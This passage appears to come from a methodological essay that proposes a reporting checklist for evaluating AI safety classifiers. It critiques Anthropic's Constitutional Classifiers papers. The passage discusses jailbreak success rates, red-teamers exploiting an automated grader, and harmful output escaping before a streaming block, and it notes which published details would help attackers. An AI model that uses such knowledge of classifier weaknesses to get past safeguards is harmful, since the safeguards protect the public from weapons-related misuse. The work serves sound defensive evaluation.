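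| 13. Counts* | The two-by-two table, with intervals that allow for related prompts | STARD-AI 30, 31 | A detection rate appears without a false positive rate | "The classifier flagged 372 of 400 attacks (93%, 95% interval 90% to 95%) and 12 of 12,000 benign emails (0.10%, 0.06% to 0.17%)." |
| 14. Expected precision | The share of flags that would be correct at a realistic prevalence | STARD-AI 28 | Readers mistake precision on a balanced benchmark for precision in use | "If one email in 10,000 is an attack, about 8.5% of flags will be correct." |
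| 15. Subgroups | Results for groups chosen in advance, with later additions marked | STARD-AI 21, 23 | An average hides a weakness | "The classifier flagged 196 of 200 direct attacks (98%) and 176 of 200 disguised ones (88%)." |

Item 13 is stricter than STARD-AI item 1, which requires at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. An announcement that gave only a detection rate would satisfy item 1. The full table of counts lets readers calculate precision, F1 or a likelihood ratio.

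Item 14 converts the rates into daily counts that a manager can plan for. At 40,000 emails a day and one attack per 10,000 emails, the classifier would catch about 3.7 of the four daily attacks and raise about 40 false alarms.

### Attackers, access and interests

| Item | What to report | Clinical basis | Failure it exposes | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16. Red-teaming | Testers' skill, hours, rewards, access and rules, with everything they found | None | Readers take a detection rate on old attacks as a measure of resistance to new ones | "Twenty experienced testers spent 600 hours. Three each found one working attack, the first after 22 hours." |
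| 17. Expiry | The date and the events that end the results' validity | None | A company keeps quoting results for attacks that have since changed | "The results lapse on 5 January 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the classifier." |
| 18. Protocol | Where readers can find the plan, when the evaluator registered it, and later changes | STARD-AI 36, 37 | The evaluator chose the outcome after seeing the results | "The developer posted the plan on 1 September 2026, five weeks before testing, and made one later change." |
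| 19. Access | Which data, code and verdicts outsiders can examine | STARD-AI 40a, 40b | Nobody outside the company can check the figures | "The emails are private, but an outside auditor recounted all 12,400 verdicts and got the same totals." |
| 20. Interests | Who paid for, designed and ran the evaluation | STARD-AI 38, 39 | A vendor picks the benchmark that suits its product | "The developer paid the evaluators $60,000 and chose the attack collection." |

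Item 19 is much easier to satisfy if the evaluator stores every verdict. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) saved every response when they tested language models that sort medical papers (*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*), so other researchers can replay all 600 runs in under an hour, even if the developer withdraws the models.

### A minimum set for a model card

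A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. It has room for a paragraph on a safety classifier, but not for 20 answers. The seven items with asterisks are those without which a reader can't tell what the two error rates refer to. For the email classifier, they would fit in a paragraph like this:

> Version 2.3 (14 August 2026) detects text that someone put in an email to make the agent do something its user did not request. It flagged 372 of 400 attacks from a June 2026 contest (93%; 95% interval 90% to 95%). Half of the attacks were disguised. It also flagged 12 of 12,000 benign emails sampled at random from September traffic (0.10%; 95% interval 0.06% to 0.17%). Two security specialists labelled the attacks. The developer fixed the threshold on 1 September, using August emails, and tested one version once.

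Some claims need one item beyond the minimum set. A developer who calculates sensitivity from production traffic should add item 7, because the figure could be badly wrong if people checked only the flagged cases. A developer who claims that a classifier is robust, or hard to jailbreak, should add item 16. The minimum set omits intended use only because a model card normally describes the product.

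### Clinical items that do not transfer

A few STARD-AI items depend on the cases being patients. Item 27 covers the time, and any treatment, between the index test and the reference standard, because a tumour can grow or shrink while the patient waits for a biopsy. A stored prompt stays the same, so the item matters only if the label depends on something that can change, such as a live web page.

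Item 17a covers whether the people reading the index test already knew the diagnosis. A radiologist who has seen the biopsy report may look harder at a scan. The label can influence a classifier's output only if the test prompt was in its training data, so item 9 of the proposed checklist replaces 17a.

Item 25 covers the demographic and clinical characteristics of the participants. A company may not know its users' ages, and collecting them just for an evaluation would not be worthwhile. The language, length and source of the prompts are usually more informative. Item 15d, on the expertise of the test's users, applies when people interpret the classifier's scores but not when the system blocks prompts automatically.

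Item 32, on adverse events, barely applies, because running a classifier on stored text harms nobody. But reviewers may have to read hundreds of descriptions of violence or abuse, and an evaluator should report any harm to them. Items 6 and 35, on ethics, still apply when people read private messages. A software company may have no ethics committee, in which case it would have to say who approved the access.

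Red-teaming and expiry have no corresponding items in STARD-AI. Health agencies do monitor for pathogens that escape detection by a test, but they do this after the accuracy study is over. The part of item 10 about how many versions the developer tried is also new. So is the check for near-copies in item 9, though clinical researchers address a similar problem when they keep all of one patient's images together.

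### What existing AI norms cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether AI models know enough to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop it. Under STREAM, a developer should report the number of test questions, who or what graded the answers, whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders, which model version took the test and which safeguards were active. The developer should also report any notable disagreement about what the results mean. STARD-AI has no item on such disagreement, and classifier evaluators could usefully adopt STREAM's.

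The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2, on how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty and illustrates its methods with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

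The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine national governments and the European Union cooperate on testing, built on the NIST draft in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, consider whether the test has enough questions, watch for test material in training data and check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. However, the guide excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A safety classifier is a safeguard, so the advice is useful for evaluating one but was not written for that purpose.

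TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* describes it as a "living guideline", which means that its makers intend to keep updating it. It was needed because, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology* explains, earlier guidelines for medical AI did not reflect that language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, or that their enormous training data may include the test. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha used the TRIPOD-LLM items on model versions and access dates, settings, prompts, the evaluation protocol and cost.

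Canada's innovation department, ISED, has published more general advice. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose and methods of a test, the exact system tested, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest.

| Norm | Written for | Proposed items it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge | 2, 5, 8, 13 (intervals only), 18 |
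| International network's guide | Automated tests of model capability | 2, 5, 9, 11 |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models in healthcare | 8, 18 |
| ISED's advice | AI evaluations in general | 1–5, 8, 13 (intervals only), 19, 20 |

An evaluator could follow STREAM and ISED's advice in full without reporting a false positive rate, how they chose the threshold, or how many unflagged cases people checked. STREAM reasonably omits these items, because a knowledge test has right and wrong answers but no benign cases to flag by mistake.

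#### How well developers meet these norms

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM's 23 criteria. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures ordinary practice, not compliance. Sixteen of the criteria were met, in full or in part, by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example test question or a description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions.

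The gaps could affect what readers concluded. OpenAI's report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology test, so a reader of that result alone would have seen no progress. The report used a version of the test in which each question had one correct option. When the test's makers used their harder version, in which a model had to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

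The problem extends well beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely compare a developer's figure with anyone else's.

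### Attackers, deadlines and private traffic

Publishing too much about a classifier's test could help people defeat the classifier. ISED warns that full publication of jailbreak tests would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Publishing the prompts or the red team's methods does carry this risk. So does reporting item 15, because an attacker who learns that the email classifier misses 12% of disguised attacks and only 2% of direct ones knows to write disguised ones.

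Most of the other items are of no use to an attacker, who gains nothing from knowing that two specialists labelled the prompts or that the developer fixed the threshold in September. For the sensitive items, ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. The email classifier's developer could publish the lowest sensitivity of any planned subgroup, 88%, and tell only an auditor which subgroup it was.

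McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the developer gives the omitted details to an independent body and includes that body's statement in the report. The statement is worth little unless it specifies what the auditor did. Counting the verdicts again, for example, would catch an arithmetic error but not a biased choice of attacks. A developer who pays the auditor should say so under item 20.

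An outside body can also hold the test data and run the classifier itself. NIST has begun a programme of this kind, which tests models on data their developers have not seen. But it will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*. Testing a safety classifier this way would keep the attacks secret and prevent the developer from tuning on them.

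#### Short release cycles

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies prepare model reports quickly, on commercial schedules, and that evaluators often work under intense time pressure. A long checklist could add to that pressure, but a developer knows the answers to most of the items before the test begins and can write them down in an afternoon. Human review takes the most time. If each review took two minutes, two specialists would need about 27 hours between them to label the email classifier's 412 candidate attacks, and one reviewer would need about 34 hours to read the 1,012 emails under item 7. Four people could finish both tasks in two days.

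Software can do much of the rest. Goehausen and Sousa describe an evaluation program that runs its checks for every release of their detector. It calculates intervals by resampling results 10,000 times and marks any dataset with fewer than 200 prompts as small. Their employer is a small vendor, so a large AI company should be able to do the same.

An urgent fix is harder to accommodate because delaying it to finish an evaluation could leave users exposed. The developer could release the fix at once, call any detection rate provisional, and publish the minimum set within a month. Reusing the same attacks for every release would also save time, but the developer would gradually tune the classifier to them, so the developer has to keep some attacks in reserve.

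#### Traffic that nobody may read

The checklist requires counts from private traffic, not message text. But someone still has to read the 1,012 emails, and a company may have promised its customers that nobody will. The company could ask for volunteers, but people who agree may send different email from those who refuse. The evaluator should therefore report how many people agreed and compare the classifier's flag rates for volunteers and everyone else, which doesn't require reading anyone's email. If the rates are similar, the volunteers' results are easier to trust, though the two groups could still differ in how many attacks they receive.

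If nobody can read any of the traffic, the evaluator has to use public emails for item 4 and say so. This test is weaker, but readers who know about the substitution can allow for it.

### Whether people follow checklists

The most damaging objection is that authors will fill in the checklist and change nothing else. Medicine has more than twenty years of mixed evidence on whether this happens.

Reporting has improved since STARD appeared, but not everywhere. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* compared heart-imaging studies from before and after 2003. The share of STARD items reported rose from 65% to 74% in MRI studies and from 62% to 79% in CT studies, but stayed at about 72% in studies of SPECT, which uses a radioactive tracer. A journal's prestige predicted good reporting better than whether its instructions to authors mentioned STARD.

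Requiring the checklist seems to work better than recommending it, though the gain is modest. The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) scored 39 of its diagnostic accuracy studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose from 18 of 29 before the change to 19.5 after it.

| What authors reported | 2015 | 2019 |
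|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a measure of its precision | 95% | 100% |
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| Whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56% | 93% |
| Whether those applying the reference standard knew the index test result | 26% | 37% |
| How the researchers handled missing data | 31% | 22% |
| Planned sample size | 5% | 11% |
| Two-by-two table | 5% | 11% |

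Flow diagrams went from uncommon to nearly universal, probably because editors can easily see whether a paper has one. Two-by-two tables are just as easy to spot, but only three of the 27 later studies had one, even though every author had to submit a checklist that included it. The editors evidently did not reject papers for omitting the table. The comparison covers one journal and has no control group, so other changes between 2015 and 2019 may explain some of the improvement. The number of studies reporting on missing data fell from 12 to six, which could easily be due to chance.

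A company that publishes its own model card has no editor. Reuel and colleagues compared cases in which a developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. Reuel and colleagues propose using software that collects the details from existing records and displays what is missing, instead of relying on people to fill in forms. This would suit items such as the classifier's version, threshold and counts, which an evaluation program can save automatically, but a person would still have to explain how they chose the attacks.

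*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of language models in kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM, a medical reporting guideline for language models, and found that authors often left out details of their data and prompts and seldom shared their code.

Even an incomplete checklist can be useful if the author publishes it. One research team left nine of the 48 entries blank in its copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, including those for sample size, registration and the availability of data and code. A reader can find those gaps in a minute with the checklist, but would have to read the whole paper to find them without it.

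Reviewers don't always agree on whether an author has reported an item. The two who scored the *Radiology* studies agreed on 85% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.70, and the kappa was 0.54 in the study of emergency ultrasound papers. Vague items make such disagreement more likely and let authors claim credit for vague answers, so the model sentences contain dates and counts. A reviewer can check "the developer fixed the threshold at 0.82 on 1 September" more easily than "the threshold was appropriate".

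Customers are probably best placed to enforce the checklist. A company buying a classifier can refuse to consider any detection rate reported without the seven minimum items, much as a journal editor can return a paper. It should not choose a classifier by the number of items completed, because a vendor that completed 19 of the 20 but left out the counts of false alarms would outscore one that reported only the minimum set.

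## Applying the checklist to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described its Constitutional Classifiers in two papers that give far more detail than most vendors do, which makes the classifiers a fair test of the checklist. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, in which Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model writes training examples from it. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described the two-stage successor.

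Both papers cover most of the seven minimum items, at least in part. Sharma and colleagues print their constitution for chemical weapons and the instructions for their automated grader, and both papers name the language models from which Anthropic built most of the classifiers. The main gaps are the threshold values, most of the dates, the two-by-two tables and any measure of how often the grader agreed with people. Publishing a measure of that agreement, such as kappa, would not help an attacker, although publishing the threshold values might.

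A QUADAS-3 reviewer would then ask how far to trust the results. The reviewer's question is how often the deployed system stops a working attempt to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how often it refuses anyone else. The ideal trial would test a single version with fixed thresholds on both kinds of traffic, and experts who could not see the system's verdicts would label every case. The table gives one reviewer's judgments of the risk of bias in four estimates from the papers.

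| Estimate | Participants | Index test | Target condition | Analysis | Main concern about applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: stopped about 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts | High | Unclear | High | High | Ten questions, all about chemical weapons |
| 2025: refused 0.38 percentage points more of 5,000 conversations | Low | Low | Low | Low | Claude.ai users only |
| 2026: about 1.4% of 7,000 red-team exchanges succeeded against the best probe | Unclear | High | High | Unclear | Attacks written before the test |
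| 2026: flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic | Low | Low | Low, as an upper limit on false alarms | Low | Traffic to one model |

These ratings don't indicate the size of an error, and some of the "high" ratings matter very little. The table leaves out the red-team results because QUADAS-3 has no domain for attackers who adapt.

### Strengths of the two papers

Very few vendors publish a false-alarm estimate as sound as the 2025 refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 conversations that they drew at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The 0.38-point rise corresponds to 19 conversations, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. Sharma and colleagues had set the thresholds using other datasets, so the sample was not used for tuning.

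The 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the program that generated variations for training, and the paper's main results have 95% error bars. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues went further and tested on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data, which is equivalent to splitting by patient. They also ran the final system for a month in "shadow deployment", classifying live traffic without blocking anything.

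### The system that people attacked and the system that refused few users

The 2025 paper's two headline results describe different systems. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first system in more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, and the second system's classifiers stopped about 95% of jailbreak attempts with only a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals.

| | Prototype | Improved system |
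|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Tested with | About 183 active red-teamers | Automatically generated attempts |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

Sharma and colleagues disclose all of this, and Anthropic's announcement of the paper also distinguishes the prototype from the updated version. But the abstract omits the prototype's 44% refusal rate. The paper contains no test of a single system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack while refusing almost nobody, but a reader who combined the two headline results would think it did.

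This is the most serious problem in either paper, because no one can calculate how the prototype would have performed with thresholds that users could tolerate. Sharma and colleagues offer partial evidence. They built an improved version with the broader list of forbidden subjects and ran it on a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts. This version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded against it than against the prototype. However, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to look for weaknesses in the new version.

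The 2026 paper provides better evidence. In it, Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the same design, with separate input and output classifiers and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. The questions, the rewards and the protected model had changed since 2025, so the rise from none to four does not measure the effect of the thresholds. Still, the prototype's result did not hold for a version that people could use.

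#### What counted as universal

The finding of no universal jailbreaks also depends on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, but their headline result counts only jailbreaks that got answers to all ten test questions. Nine reports described jailbreaks that got answers to at least seven, at half the detail of an unprotected model. If seven out of ten is enough, there could be up to nine universal jailbreaks. Under the stricter standard of detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, which supports the paper's conclusion.

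One other report first appeared to succeed completely, but it depended on an implementation error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but someone judging the deployed system should count it.

The exclusions from the bounty results are harmless. Red-teamers submitted 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues removed 17 because they were not applicable, nine because they attacked the wrong subject and two because later submissions replaced them, leaving 85. They state that none of the original 113 answered all ten questions, so the exclusions cannot have removed a complete success.

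Even if none of 183 testers found a universal jailbreak, the rule of three means that up to about 1.6% of similar testers might be able to find one with similar effort.

### Ten questions behind 5,681 attempts

Every attempt in the automated test was a variation on one of ten questions about chemical weapons, with an average of 568 attempts per question. The 2025 paper calculates its error bars as if these attempts were independent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the 2026 system, gives an attack success rate of 4.4% for the earlier system, which means the earlier system stopped 95.6% of attempts. The table applies the design effect to the 95.6% figure.

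| Correlation between attempts on one question | Effective number of attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,681 | 95.0% to 96.1% |
| 0.01 | 852 | 94% to 97% |
| 0.05 | 194 | 92% to 98% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 90% to 98% |

Nobody has published the correlation, but the bounty results allow a guess because the ten questions varied greatly in difficulty. Red-teamers got an answer to the easiest question in more than 30 of the 85 reports and to the hardest in only four. If the success counts for the other eight were spread evenly between those extremes, the correlation would be about 0.05. The guess is rough because the bounty used other questions and a different system. A correlation of 0.05 would mean an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way, roughly six times what the published error bars imply.

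This doesn't undermine the paper's main comparison, since the same model without classifiers stopped only 14% of the attempts. It would matter to a buyer choosing between this system and a rival that stopped 93%. The test did not include questions about biological weapons, so no interval of this kind covers them.

### Thresholds, discarded attempts and the grader

Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms on WildChat and OR-Bench below set limits. They do not make clear whether this dataset included the 5,681 held-out attempts. They call these attempts "held out" because they used techniques missing from the training variations, so the researchers could still have used them to set the thresholds.

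Choosing the thresholds on the test data would probably have inflated the detection rate only slightly. If the 5,681 attempts were independent, choosing the best of twenty threshold pairs would add at most about half a percentage point. But the attempts cluster around ten questions, which could raise that to a point or two. The choice would not affect the refusal rate on Claude.ai.

#### Attempts that a language model removed

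Before the test, Sharma and colleagues used language models to identify and remove attempts that had failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. This is mostly a strength, because a garbled prompt that no model can answer is not worth detecting, and a test set full of such prompts would be a poor measure of protection against working attacks.

The language models may have removed some working attacks because they did not recognise the answers as harmful, and a classifier might well miss the same attacks. If the filter wrongly removed 300 working attacks and the classifiers would have caught half of them, the detection rate would be about 93% instead of 96%. The paper does not give the number removed, so readers can't judge how plausible this scenario is.

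The held-out attempts may also have been easier to detect. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their output classifiers did better on them than on familiar attempts. They suggest that many of the held-out jailbreaks made the protected model's answers worse, and that bad answers looked more suspicious. They do not estimate this effect, but an evaluator could do so by reporting detection separately for attempts that left the answers clear and useful.

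#### A grader that red-teamers exploited

To grade an answer, Sharma and colleagues had a language model list the key facts in answers from an unprotected model. Another model then counted how many of those facts appeared in the answer under test. Sharma and colleagues concede that the most successful red-teamers mainly exploited this grading. Their answers scored well but were less useful than an unprotected model's.

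In the bounty, such errors counted against the classifiers, so correcting them would improve the result. The automated test is more exposed to the opposite error, where the grader mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one and an attempt that got past both classifiers is counted as stopped. If the grader missed one harmful answer in five and made no other mistakes, the true attack success rate would be 5.5% instead of 4.4%. If it missed half, the rate would be 8.8%.

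Sharma and colleagues took some precautions. For the automated test, they lowered the required coverage from half of the usual topics to a quarter, which makes misses less likely. They also had a model check that the answer addressed the original question, and they reviewed some outputs by hand. A reader still needs the results of a blind human review of a few hundred answers, including ones that the grader had passed as harmless.

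The automated test also ran the output classifier on complete answers, but in use the classifier has to stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues checked about 10,000 outputs and found that harmful information had appeared before the block in 1.17% of attempts. Allowing for this would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

### Tuning on the test exchanges in 2026

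Cunningham and colleagues avoided the 2025 paper's uncertainty about thresholds. To compare probes with fine-tuned classifiers, they set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then measured attack success on about 7,000 red-team exchanges.

When Anthropic combined two classifiers, it did use those exchanges to choose the weights, picking those that gave the lowest attack success rate. This breaks the basic rule against tuning on test data, but it hardly matters here, because equal weights did almost as well for the combination Anthropic recommends. The production system uses nearly equal weights of 55% and 45%.

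They also compared training methods, smoothing settings and numbers of model layers on the same exchanges. The best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. If the exchanges were independent, choosing the best of ten equally good probes would make the rate look about 0.2 percentage points lower than it is. Exchanges from one red-teamer are probably related, so the bias could be somewhat larger, but it probably wouldn't change which methods did well.

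The denominator could matter far more. The 1.4% is a share of all the exchanges, and Cunningham and colleagues do not state how many contained a harmful answer. Only about 16% of the red-teamers' prompts in the 2025 sample succeeded against a model without safeguards, apparently because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions. If the 2026 exchanges were similar, the probe stopped about 91% of the harmful ones, not the 98.6% that a reader might infer. This does not affect the ranking of the classifiers, because all of them classified the same exchanges.

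Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring was also optimistic, because they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful. The 2025 check suggests an error of about one percentage point, which was small relative to a success rate of 4.4% but would be large relative to 1.4%.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The 2026 paper compares its 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Anthropic's post about the new system calls the change an 87% drop, but the paper's two figures measure different things.

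| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Rise in refusals after adding classifiers | Share of traffic flagged |
| Unit | Conversation | Query |
| Sample | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The difference in units, conversations versus queries, could by itself account for most of the gap. If conversations averaged five queries and each affected conversation had one refusal, then 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries.

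Cunningham and colleagues' own results allow a fairer comparison. Their version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system's 0.050% is a drop of about 32%. Two intermediate systems refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth as much compute as the less compute-intensive of those two. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Cunningham and colleagues describe the production refusal rates in the appendix as coming from each system's first week in use, but attribute the 0.05% in the main text to the month-long shadow deployment.

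Anthropic's post also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although neither the post nor the paper mentions anyone checking which queries were harmless. The slip is minor because the flag rate is still an upper limit on the false positive rate.

Scientists could still see a much higher false positive rate than the 0.05% average. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat and found that the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals on Claude.ai. The false positive rate was 26% on GPQA chemistry questions, which are very difficult, and 1.5% on easier ones. Cunningham and colleagues say their probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, but they give no rate. A university chemistry department can't predict its own false positive rate from the 0.05%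 average, and would need results like those in the 2025 paper for the current system.

### Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic has since changed how it looks for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method to match the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the system did better than human participants in 23 of 24 tests, within 48 hours.

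Anthropic can now test its classifiers against an automated system stronger than its bounty participants, which partly answers the worry that those participants are weaker than a well-funded attacker. But if the system can outdo hundreds of people in two days, then 1,700 hours of human effort without a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence that none was within reach. However, the comparison involved newer classifiers, and we can't infer from the system's win how many jailbreaks either side found.

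A second report, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), concerns misuse that classifiers miss. It describes asking Claude to assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reference standard is therefore another classifier, so any harmful conversations that both miss would make the true sensitivity lower than 78%.

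Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This doesn't establish how many harmful conversations those methods missed, or whether any concerned the weapons that the Constitutional Classifiers target.
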